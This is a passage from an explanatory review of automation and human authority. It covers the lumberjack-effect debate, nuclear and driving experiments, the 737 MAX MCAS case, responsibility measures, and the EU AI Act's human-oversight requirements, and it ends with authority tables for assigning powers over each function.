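If there were no ties, an average of 0.51 would mean that the more automated condition did better in about three of every four pairs, and an average of −0.34 would mean that it did worse in about two of every three.

The benefit in routine work is the most consistent result, with tau positive in 12 of the 16 experiments and negative in only one. The drawbacks are less consistent. Performance after a breakdown was clearly worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments. Awareness fell in five of eleven experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The evidence on workload is weaker than it looks in the table. In two experiments, more automation made the work feel harder, and the researchers' test statistic (t = −1.28 for 12 experiments) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11,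 not 0.056.

Ranks also leave out the size of the effects. An aid that saves one second gets the same tau as one that saves a minute if both differences are significant. A small experiment is more likely to miss a real difference and record a tie, and the researchers acknowledged that this may have hidden some trends. Because manual work always ranked 0, part of the correlation in any experiment that included it may reflect the difference between having an aid and having none. That difference could exist even if a simple aid and an elaborate one had the same effect.

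A bigger problem for single scores is that every comparison was made within one experiment. The second-ranked conditions in a flight experiment and a process-control experiment may have nothing in common. If the hospital with System B added automatic diagnosis, the results would suggest better routine work and more trouble after a breakdown. But they can't be used to predict whether System A's staff or System B's would cope better, because the ranking behind these predictions doesn't order those two systems.

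### One boundary or a whole scale

The researchers also looked for what made the trade-off stronger or weaker. Expertise, the number of simultaneous tasks and the display design made no visible difference, although with so few experiments the analysis could easily have missed a real influence. They found the effect of practice time hard to judge because more complex tasks usually need more practice. The trade-off did seem to depend on whether an experiment crossed the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action. Hospital software crosses this boundary when it goes from naming the likely illness to recommending a drug.

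In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the researchers reported an average tau of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The −0.90 is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Their taus are −0.82 and −1, which average −0.91. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The 0.68 is slightly doubtful too, since the six published values average 0.74.

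Removing these two experiments also halves the average for performance after a breakdown, from −0.34 to −0.17.

A reasonable explanation for a boundary at this point is that people remember things better when they have produced them themselves, so someone who has to choose an action is likely to keep a better grasp of the situation. For example, a nurse has to think about the patient's condition to choose a drug but can approve the software's choice without doing so.

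If the boundary is what matters, an overall degree of automation is the wrong thing to measure. A manager would learn most from the profile's third entry, which shows how far the machine selects actions. For the two hospitals, it would predict that System A's staff, who still choose the treatments, will cope better with a breakdown than System B's staff, who receive suggested doses. The overall degree gives no prediction here, because neither profile dominates the other.

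The experiments don't show which of these two views is right, because crossing the boundary usually meant more automation in total as well. An experiment could separate them by comparing a machine that only selects actions, at (0, 0, 2, 0), with one that only gathers and analyses information, at (2, 2, 0, 0). There is also some evidence that the boundary doesn't explain everything. One experiment outside the group of six had a tau of −0.84 for performance after a breakdown, which lies between the figures for the two experiments inside the group.

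The researchers advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever those people may have to take over. This advice does not depend on knowing a system's overall degree of automation. The researchers also questioned the common advice that a medium level of automation is best, because they found no level up to which automation brought benefits without risk.

### Students and professionals

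Most of the participants were students who had learned the task for the experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of the 18 experiments used other participants, and reported the results of those four separately. The table gives the taus for these four experiments, with a dash where an experiment did not include the measure.

| Participants | Setting | Routine performance | After a breakdown | Awareness |
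|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, not experts in the task | Complex scenarios in a commercial simulator | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Military personnel with some relevant expertise | Futuristic scenarios in a laboratory simulator | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | Simulator of medium realism | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | Full flight simulator | 1 | – | – |

The four experiments have an average tau of 0.05 for routine performance, while the other twelve average 0.66. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may support predictions about simple work, but they see little sign of the same pattern in complex work. They also doubt that more data would help, because they think a complex plant differs in kind from a laboratory task and that its behaviour can't be worked out from measurements of simpler systems.

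Their table is weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect than it looks. One of the military experiments had six participants, and the other had three for each form of automation. With so few participants, even a substantial effect may not be statistically significant, and the ranking method then records it as a tie. More importantly, only the air traffic experiment measured performance after a breakdown. The other three therefore can't show whether professionals perform worse after a breakdown when the system is more automated, so they don't support the claim that the effect disappears among professionals.

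### Procedures in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning had data from professionals at the Halden Reactor Project, the research programme whose simulator records had not yielded a consistent automation index. In a 2009 study there, automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers expected the operators to lose touch with the process, and looked for signs of this in performance data, recordings and interviews. A process expert also pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to be no longer following what the automation was doing, or "out of the loop". Jamieson and Skraaning report 17 probable cases of this, against 127 in which the operators seemed to be following. After experts had examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. The study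 did not compare high automation with low, so it can't show whether a lower degree would have been even better.

Two experiments from 2002 did vary the degree of automation. Both used a computer system that helps operators work through a plant's written step-by-step procedures for tests and emergencies. The system can automate more or less of that work.

The French electricity company EDF hosted one of the studies in its simulator. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but the degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload, awareness or performance when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest this may be because most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and because participants worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the procedure system.

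The other experiment avoided these weaknesses, and the dispute came to centre on its results. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a full nuclear plant simulator. Each crew worked under four degrees of procedure automation, starting with manual work.

The crews first spent about half an hour testing the system that relieves excess pressure in the plant, opening and closing 16 small pilot valves that each control a larger relief valve. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crew was supposed to notice the failure and shut a separate block valve. Later the researchers introduced a disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as a leak, and then the reactor shut down automatically. Both events brought the pressure relief system back into use, so the plant could lose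 coolant if the crew had not dealt with the stuck valve.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported that the degree of automation had no detectable effect on how well the crews handled the failure or on their workload. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. In their earlier presentation of the data, the result for awareness had p = 0.05, and the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation.

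The more automated the procedures were, however, the worse the operators rated their cooperation with the automation and the more they reported being out of the loop. These differences were statistically more reliable than the difference in awareness, and Jamieson and Skraaning counted the out-of-the-loop ratings as support for the lumberjack effect. But they gave more weight to what the crews did, and concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

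### Whether the automation had failed

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the original hypothesis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). The four, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, agreed that its lack of professionals doing realistic work was an obvious drawback. But they argued that the nuclear experiment had not tested the hypothesis properly.

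Wickens and colleagues' most basic objection was that the fault was in the plant, where a valve stuck, while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when people lose the automation they depend on or when it misleads them. Testing it would have required the procedure system to stop working, recommend a wrong step or fail to warn of a dangerous condition. They pointed out that an aid for managing faults, if it keeps working, might well help people manage a fault.

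In the hospital, for example, a patient may have an allergic reaction while the infusion pump is running normally. The pump has not failed, and a nurse may notice the reaction sooner because the pump has freed her from other work. If the pump instead delivers ten times the right dose, she has to notice the pump's error. The nuclear experiment is closer to the allergic reaction, but it partly resembles the overdose because the stuck valve stopped the automatic procedure and the crew had to work out why.

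The experiment also did not measure routine performance. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off in which more automation improves performance in routine operation but worsens it when the automation fails, so an experiment that covers only failures can test at most half of it. However, the untested half already has the better support, and designers mainly want to use the hypothesis to anticipate failures.

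The researchers measured awareness in an unusual way, by asking operators after each scenario to rate how important various plant measurements had been and checking whether their ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues replied that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. They thought the measure partly reflected general knowledge of the plant and missed what the crews knew as the failure developed. Their objection seriously weakens the claim that automation improved awareness, but it does not show that awareness fell.

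They also thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' own ratings too readily. The questions about being out of the loop were the most relevant to the hypothesis, and the answers supported it. They asked why such ratings should be collected at all if they are no use to designers.

Finally, with only eight crews, the experiment may have had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. If the crews differed greatly from one another, those differences could have hidden a real decline in performance, so the lack of a significant result would not show that automation made no difference.

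In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. Their strongest answer was on statistical power. They added two scenarios from the same series of experiments, which gave them a power of 94% by their calculation, and still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They also thought it inconsistent to reject their measure of awareness when the meta-analysis had accepted indirect ones, such as how often people followed a machine's wrong advice.

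More scenarios of the same kind can't answer the objection about the valve, however. The experiment supports the narrower claim that automating these procedures did not make experienced crews detectably worse at dealing with a fault in the plant. This is useful to control room designers, but it doesn't show how the same crews would manage if the procedure system gave them a wrong instruction.

### What counts as a failure

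In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Jamieson and Skraaning argued that researchers had never made clear which failures are suitable for testing predictions about people, and that definitions of automation failure can be too narrow as well as too broad. They used three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition, under which automation has failed only if it loses its own functions.

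They distinguished simple failures, such as a loss of power to the automation, from failures that arise in the system around it. If a loose sensor wrongly shows that a patient's blood pressure is falling, an infusion pump may raise the dose as its designers intended. The software and motor are working correctly, but the nurse has to deal with a dangerous machine. Another kind of failure comes from the way people and machines interact, such as when the automation enters a mode that nobody expects.

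One commentary published with the article used these categories to classify 93 failures in experiments on automated driving. In 82 of these failures, the car entered an unexpected or hidden mode, and only two experiments used a failure that arose in the wider system. If people respond differently to different kinds of failure, a correlation from such a narrow sample may not hold for the failures operators meet in practice.

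The exchange also reopened the argument about the nuclear experiment. One critic, who otherwise sided with Wickens and colleagues, accepted the stuck valve as representative of many automation failures, but noted that every crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so it was no longer a surprise after the first. Another commentary similarly objected that most experiments present several failures in one session, even though people often miss the first failure of a machine they trust and catch the later ones. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that their crews had not simply learned the solution. Some never found the block valve, and others used it in one scenario but were slow to use it in the next.

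The two sides also disagreed about what the hypothesis predicts. Its defenders said that more automation makes trouble more likely, and that factors such as training, competing tasks and good displays raise or lower the risk. On that reading, a few experiments that found no effect would be weak evidence against it. Jamieson and Skraaning read it as a general prediction, so the effect should appear in realistic work even without other factors that strengthen it. The first reading is easier to defend, but it makes the degree of automation less useful as a predictor, because a manager would also have to know about the training, workload and displays to predict much from it.

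The defenders also pointed to accidents. One commentary attributed 58% of the 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents in Gawron's review to pilots being out of the loop or losing awareness. This shows that the problem occurs among trained professionals. To show that it becomes more common with more automation, we would also need to know how often it occurred in less automated aircraft and how many highly automated flights ended safely.

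One commentary proposed using Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly data support the absence of an effect. That would at least let researchers distinguish an experiment that found evidence of no difference from one that was too small to detect one.

### Newer tests

A recent nuclear experiment is more favourable to high automation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, divided an operator's work into gathering information, diagnosing and acting, and defined several degrees of automation from the levels at these steps. They compared the degrees in a simulation of controlling a steam generator. The two they call "consensual operation" and "high automation" did best overall, and they conclude that these arrangements could make nuclear plants safer and more efficient. The result fits the benefit that the meta-analysis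 found in routine work. But an overall ranking can't show which arrangement would be best if the automation failed, and given the lumberjack effect, it might be a different one.

Driving has produced far more data. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared manual driving with SAE Level 2, where the driver must still watch the road. They could use effect sizes, so their results show how large the differences were in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary.

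| Measure | Difference with Level 2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower | 0.503 |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | 0.51 higher | under 0.001 |
| Doing other things, such as using a phone | 0.28 higher | 0.017 |

Level 2 automation did not reduce drivers' workload overall, although the car controlled steering and speed. When drivers had a side task in both conditions, they rated manual driving as more demanding than Level 2 driving, by 0.58 standard deviations. Without a side task, the ratings did not differ significantly. Vasta and Biondi suggest that supervising the car may replace one set of tasks with another.

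The increase in looking away is the most reliable of the three results. It appeared for glances at the instrument panel and for glances elsewhere, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had published only the studies that supported it. They did find signs of this publication bias for the other two measures. The increase in side activities came mostly from three groups of drivers in simulators, where it was 0.76. On real roads it was 0.11 and not significant, but an experimenter sat in the car in nearly all the road studies, which may have discouraged some drivers from using their phones.

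These results support part of the reasoning behind the lumberjack effect, since drivers who look away more are probably less aware of the traffic around them. They do not test whether more automation leads to worse performance when it fails, because the review did not measure how well drivers took over after a failure. A comparison of two levels also cannot show whether the problem grows with each further level of automation.

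Even a reliable increase in looking away would mean different things at different levels. At Level 2, a driver who looks at her phone is neglecting a task that is still hers, whereas at Level 4 she could look at it for the whole motorway journey without neglecting anything.

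## Who holds authority over a function

SAE's driving levels specify who has to watch the road and who may intervene, but each level fixes both together. To describe them separately, we can divide authority over a function into six powers, which different people and machines may hold.

| Power | What its holder may do | Example with a drug pump |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Suggest an action | The software suggests 6 millilitres an hour |
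| Decide | Choose the action | The nurse accepts 6 or enters another rate |
| Act | Carry the action out | The pump changes the rate |
| Veto | Stop an action that someone else has chosen | A pharmacist cancels the change |
| Set limits | Fix the range within which others may decide or act | The hospital sets a maximum of 8 |
| Take back control | Take over the function from whoever has it | The nurse switches the pump to manual |

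This pump would be at about level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the level leaves out the pharmacist and the hospital's maximum. If the hospital raised the maximum from 8 to 80, the level would stay the same, but a mistake that everyone missed could now give the patient ten times as much of the drug.

A veto is weaker than the power to take back control. Suppose the pump is running at a rate of 4, the patient needs 5, and the software keeps suggesting 6. A nurse who can only refuse the suggestion has to leave the rate at 4, but one who can switch to manual can set it to 5.

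### Authority, ability and responsibility

Someone can have authority without being able to use it. Ability depends on skill, knowledge, time, information and tools. A hospital may give a nurse the authority to cancel a change, but if she has only thirty seconds to do it, she can't do it from another room.

Responsibility applies both before and after an event. The hospital gives the nurse the duty of keeping the dose safe, and she may later have to answer for what happened. A sensible rule for designers is to give nobody more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Where a machine has the authority, the people who built, approved or deployed it should answer for the result.

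Organisations can easily break this rule without noticing. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe a "double bind" in which an operator has a duty but too little authority to fulfil it. They add that even an operator with full authority may make little difference if, for example, all her information comes from the machine, as when a doctor relies on System A's diagnosis.

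### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them higher. To compensate for their effect in certain conditions, it added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable part of the tail. ASIS International's *Congressional report on 737s* describes how faulty sensors triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. On both flights, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to right the aircraft. The two crashes killed 346 people.

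The MCAS on those flights was more powerful than the system Boeing had first described to the FAA. Boeing originally intended it to prevent stalls at high speed and indicated that it would not activate often. In 2016, after test flights had begun, Boeing extended it to low-speed stalls and increased its power to turn the nose down. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that the Department of Transportation's inspector general found Boeing had submitted no documents to the FAA detailing this change.

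FAA flight-test staff knew about the changes to MCAS, but according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, the FAA engineer who reviewed the system's safety assessment did not. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training, and that the person who approved this had not heard about the changes either. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, so it was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA, according to the inspector general, quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

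In terms of the six powers, MCAS could decide to lower the nose and do so without proposing it to anyone. Boeing set the limits on its movements and later raised them. The pilots could still take back control using the procedure for a stabiliser that moved without their command. A statement in Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* refers to a safety directive that re-emphasised this procedure. But pilots who had never heard of MCAS were less able to recognise what was happening and use the procedure in time.

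The pilots were still responsible for saving the aircraft if MCAS went wrong, and the design relied on their doing so. Yet the safety assessment that Boeing gave the FAA left out key assumptions about how pilots would react, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* concludes that FAA technical staff would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower other flight controls if they had known its details. The committee considers this overpowering a major factor in both crashes.

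An overall level of automation would barely have reflected the 2016 change to MCAS. The system acted without the pilots' approval before and after the change, so its place on Sheridan and Verplank's scale would be the same. Its profile would also be the same, because the software already read the sensor, assessed the danger, selected the response and moved the stabiliser. A count of automated functions might rise by one if protection from low-speed stalls counted as a separate function. But none of these measures includes how far the software may move the stabiliser.

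In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed "MCAS Trim Authority" as a safety issue, using "authority" in the narrower engineering sense of how far a system can move a control surface. It separately listed MCAS's dependence on one sensor, its repeated commands and the crew's ability to recognise and respond to a failure. The increase in MCAS's power was therefore only one of several causes. Even the stronger version might not have activated if MCAS had checked one sensor against another.

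### Limits that pilots can and cannot override

Limits can also apply to people. On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, computers translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal operation, they prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot pushes the stick. On Boeing's 777, the control wheel pushes back once the bank passes about 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further by applying more force.

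In both the Airbus and the Boeing, the pilot steers and a computer helps keep the bank angle within a limit, so the two aircraft might well be given the same level of automation for steering. But the computers' authority differs, because the Airbus computers can prevent the pilot from banking more steeply, while the Boeing computers can only discourage it.

The main argument for a fixed limit is that the pilot can manoeuvre as hard as the limit allows in an emergency without worrying about going too far. The main argument against it is that the designers may not have foreseen every emergency. A pilot about to hit a mountain might reasonably prefer to exceed the limit and risk damaging the aircraft. Computers can also enforce a limit at the wrong moment if their sensors fail, much as a faulty sensor triggered MCAS.

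Which kind is better therefore depends on how often people will have a good reason to go beyond the limit. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example where they almost never will. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing, and pilots can use it only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. Pilots lose very little by not having the choice, and the lock prevents a potentially disastrous mistake.

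Many designers nevertheless hold that a person must always have the final say. For cars, however, *Theoretical framework designing human centered automotive automation systems* argues that in critical situations a better way of handing over control can improve how drivers and automation work together, even when the system has final authority.

### Whether automation and human control can both be high

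Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to the idea that more automation must mean less human control. He finds this idea in Sheridan and Verplank's levels and in SAE's. He proposes separate scales for automation and human control, and argues that designers should often aim for high values on both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while its owner previews the picture, decides when to take it and can touch the screen to change the focus.

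Shneiderman allows for exceptions. An airbag has to deploy too fast for anyone to intervene, and someone learning the piano wants to play it herself. He also warns against excessive automation, giving MCAS as an example, and against excessive human control, which can be remedied with locks such as the one on reverse thrust.

He illustrates the two scales with four ways of giving a patient pain medication:

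| Design | Automation | Human control | Who chooses when to give a dose | Who chooses how much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drip with a fixed amount | Low | Low | Nobody during use | Nobody during use |
| Pump that chooses doses from sensor data | High | Low | Machine | Machine |
| Pump with a trigger | Low | High | Patient, with a lockout between doses | Patient, up to a total |
| Pump with a trigger and sensors | High | High | Patient, with protection against overdoses | Machine |

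The fourth design makes good use of both the patient and the machine. Sensors cannot measure how much pain a patient feels, so she squeezes the trigger when she needs relief, and the machine works out a suitable dose from her condition. Shneiderman is right that automating this calculation need not take away her ability to request relief.

But the patient has less control than in the third design, because the machine now sets the dose. Both designs count as high in human control only if we treat her remaining control over timing as enough. That control is also limited, because a pump with a trigger typically has a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes. If she asks for another dose during that time, the pump does not deliver it.

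For any single decision, more authority for the machine therefore still means less for the person. High automation and high human control can coexist if they concern different decisions, or if the machine acts first and a person can change the result, as with the camera's focus. Shneiderman could fairly reply that he never meant people to win every disagreement, since he recommends locks himself. But a rating for human control then has to combine wins and losses over several decisions, which raises the same problem of weights as any other composite score. Shneiderman calls for research on objective measures of both control and autonomy.

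### Keeping the final decision

A common way to divide authority is to let a machine prepare a decision and leave the last step to a person. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested this with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. They had to keep the aircraft on a path, respond to changes in lights and gauges, and attack targets on the ground. Only the attacks were ever automated. Under full automation, the computer found and identified each target, chose a weapon and fired it. Under partial automation, the computer did everything except fire, and the pilot checked the target and weapon before firing. The pilots also flew without automation.

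They followed the path most accurately under full automation and least accurately with no automation. But they responded to the lights and gauges faster when they kept control of the weapon, averaging 3.28 seconds, compared with 3.81 under full automation.

Hancock attributes the faster responses to the difference in authority. Under partial automation, no weapon could fire without the pilots' consent, so they could safely look away from the targets. Under full automation, the computer might fire while they were looking elsewhere, and Hancock had told them to keep checking its work. He had also programmed the computer to choose the wrong weapon for the last target. All but one of the pilots noticed, but they could not stop the shot.

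Hancock expected full automation to feel more demanding, because the pilots would have responsibility without control. Their workload ratings showed no such difference, but he suggests the four-to-six-minute trials may have been too short to reveal one.

Hancock concludes that pilots should keep the final decision because of its effect on performance. His results support this only weakly. Each form of automation was better for one of the pilots' other jobs, and both differences only just reached statistical significance. He acknowledges that it is hard to weigh half a second of response time against accuracy in flying. A better reason for leaving the release to pilots is that somebody should be accountable for it, regardless of how quickly they respond.

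A final decision can also be a formality. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six actions, but the software disabled some as unsafe, so participants could select six, four, two or one, depending on their group. They could also reject every action. In the last emergency, all the actions led to a crash.

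Afterwards, participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than the others. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly. Participants with a single action could in theory approve or veto it, but a veto would not save the drone, and across all the groups participants rejected all the available actions in less than 2% of decisions.

The group with one action also made the most accurate decisions before the final crash, while the other three groups did equally well as one another. So the restriction improved performance only when it removed all real choice. The participants were volunteers in a simulation with nothing at stake, and people can feel less responsible than they are. Still, how responsible they felt matched their actual powers better than their formal ones.

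### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer tried to calculate how much a person contributes to what a system does. They call this causal responsibility and distinguish it from legal responsibility, moral responsibility, and the duties that come with a role. Their measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has 0.

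If Z is the action that the system finally carries out, the human share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

The Y variables describe the machine's part: the information it collected (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis (Yₐ) and the action it selected (Yₛ). H(Z) is our uncertainty about the final action when we know none of these variables, and the top of the fraction is the uncertainty that remains when we know them all. The human share is 0 if the Y variables always determine the action, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if knowing them doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all.

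For a yes-or-no recommendation that a person can accept or reverse, the formula becomes H(X | Y) / H(X), where Y is the recommendation and X the person's decision. Suppose software recommends a treatment to half the patients and advises against it for the rest. A doctor reverses 11% of the recommendations in each direction. She then decides for and against the treatment equally often, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

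−0.11 × log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 × log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 bits.

Her share is therefore about 0.5, although she reverses only one recommendation in nine. The next table gives her share for other reversal rates, again with the same rate in both directions.

| Recommendations reversed | Human share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 11% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 89% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 |

A doctor who always does the opposite of what the software recommends has a share of 0, because we can still predict her decision exactly from the recommendation, while a doctor who decides by tossing a coin has a share of 1.

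The measure doesn't distinguish informed reversals from random ones, because the formula does not include whether a decision was right. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 110 are wrong, half in each direction. One doctor examines the patients and reverses exactly those 110, so all 1,000 decisions are right. Another reverses 110 at random, half in each direction. Both doctors have a share of 0.5, but on average the second corrects about 12 errors and reverses about 98 correct recommendations. That leaves about 804 right decisions, fewer than the 890 the software got right on its own.

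Douer and Meyer (2019) found something similar in an experiment reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. Sixty students played factory inspectors who judged from an item's length whether it was defective, with help from a classifier's red or green signal. The researchers varied how easy the lengths were to tell apart and whether the classifier was right 69% or 87% of the time. They compared the students' actual share with the share they would have had by combining both sources of information in the best way.

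| Student's own judgement | Classifier | Best share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

Students with poor judgement and a good classifier had nearly four times the optimal share of causal responsibility, and the excess consisted largely of mistakes. They would have done better by ignoring the items and always following the classifier's signal.

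Douer and Meyer mainly conclude that putting a person in the loop does not ensure that she contributes anything. They do not claim that a higher human share is always better. In their 2018 model of a weapon system, the best human share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, if both weigh the possible outcomes the same way.

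The measure is less useful for describing authority. A doctor who checks every recommendation, finds no errors and reverses none has a share of 0, even though she would have stopped a wrong treatment. The model also leaves out time, so it can give the same share whether the operator must approve an attack or can only veto it. As with the pump at levels 5 and 6, the two arrangements have opposite results if the operator is absent. The calculation also assumes that behaviour is stable, so it may mislead if the doctor is still learning or getting tired.

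For single events, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, add a measure of how reasonable the person's action was. It compares the expected benefit of the chosen action, U(chosen), with that of the best action available, U(best), using what the person knew at the time:

reasonableness = e^U(chosen) / e^U(best).

The best action scores 1, and an action whose expected benefit is one unit lower scores about 0.37. The score helps distinguish the two doctors, since a random reversal will often go against the evidence. But it depends on the action, not the reasoning behind it, so a lucky guess can also score 1. It also depends on the unit of benefit. If the unit were ten times smaller, the same gap would be ten units and the score would fall from 0.37 to about 0.00005.

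### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) notes that these include systems for dispatching emergency services, systems for the triage of emergency patients, and safety components of critical infrastructure. Article 14 sets out what the people who oversee such a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

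- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a stop

The article therefore covers both ability and authority. Understanding and interpreting the system are abilities, while the right to override or stop it comes close to a veto and the power to take back control. Developers have to design the system so that people can do all of these things. A separate article requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An override switch would not be enough under these rules if its users did not know about the system it controlled, as was the case with the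 737 MAX pilots.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A triage system could therefore comply at level 5, where staff approve each decision, or at level 6, where they have time to veto it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* similarly argues that people can have meaningful control over a swarm of drones without directing every movement.

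Judging whether an overseer's powers are real enough is harder. Participants in the drone experiment who had only one selectable action could reject it, so formally they could disregard the software's output. Faas and colleagues argue that such a pseudo-choice should not satisfy the Act. Whether an overseer can reverse an output also depends on the function. Staff can move a patient up the queue after a triage system has ranked her too low, but they cannot take back a drug that a pump has already delivered, so they need to be able to intervene before the dose reaches the patient.

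Douer and Meyer's measure could not show whether a hospital complies with Article 14, because the article concerns what overseers are able to do, while the measure depends on how often they change the result.

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

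## Recording authority task by task

Instead of reducing these powers to a number, we can write down who holds each one. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the functions, including those that only people perform.
2. Choose how finely to divide them.
3. Record who holds each power over each function, and who is responsible for the result.
4. Record what each person or machine must know, or be able to do, so that the others can do their part.
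5. Look for gaps, such as a veto that its holder has no time to use, and for conflicts, such as two people who can each undo the other's decision.

### An authority table for System B

The result is an authority table, which shows who holds which powers for each function in each circumstance. The table below covers System B in normal conditions only. In this example, a nurse approves every dose, a pharmacist may cancel it, and the hospital sets a maximum rate. A dash means nobody holds a separate power of that kind.

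| Function | Proposes | Decides | Acts | Can veto | Sets limits | Can take back control | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting alarms | Software | Nurse | Nurse | – | – | – | Nurse |
| Diagnosing | – | Doctor | Doctor | – | – | – | Doctor |
| Setting the dose | Software | Nurse | Software | Pharmacist | Hospital | – | Nurse |
| Starting the pump | – | Software | Pump | – | – | – | Nurse |
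| Holding the rate and stopping at the end | – | Software | Pump | – | Hospital | Nurse | Nurse |

The pharmacist can veto a dose, but the pump starts as soon as the nurse approves it, so the drug may reach the patient before the pharmacist has seen the order. The hospital could prevent this by making the pump wait for the pharmacist's check. That change would leave System B's profile at (1, 0, 1, 2) and its total with equal weights at 4.

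The last column shows that the nurse is responsible for starting the pump, holding the rate and stopping it, although the software decides all three. She therefore has to keep checking a pump that, according to the profile, runs on its own.

The pharmacist's authority also conflicts with the nurse's. If the pharmacist cancels a dose change during an infusion, the nurse can switch the pump to manual and set the new rate anyway. The hospital may want her to have that power, but it should decide that in advance.

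Recording what people need to know reveals another gap. The right dose depends on the diagnosis, but nothing in the table ensures that the nurse is told or the software is updated if the doctor revises the diagnosis while the pump is running. A score doesn't capture any of these problems because it measures how much of the work the machine does, not timing or communication.

### A level for each function of a spacecraft

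Engineers also need a way to choose the arrangement that an authority table describes. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003) describes how a NASA team did this for SMART, prototype flight-management software for a planned vehicle called the Orbital Space Plane. The team members had different ideas of what autonomy was and how to measure it. They concluded that they should choose a level of autonomy for each function rather than one for the whole system.

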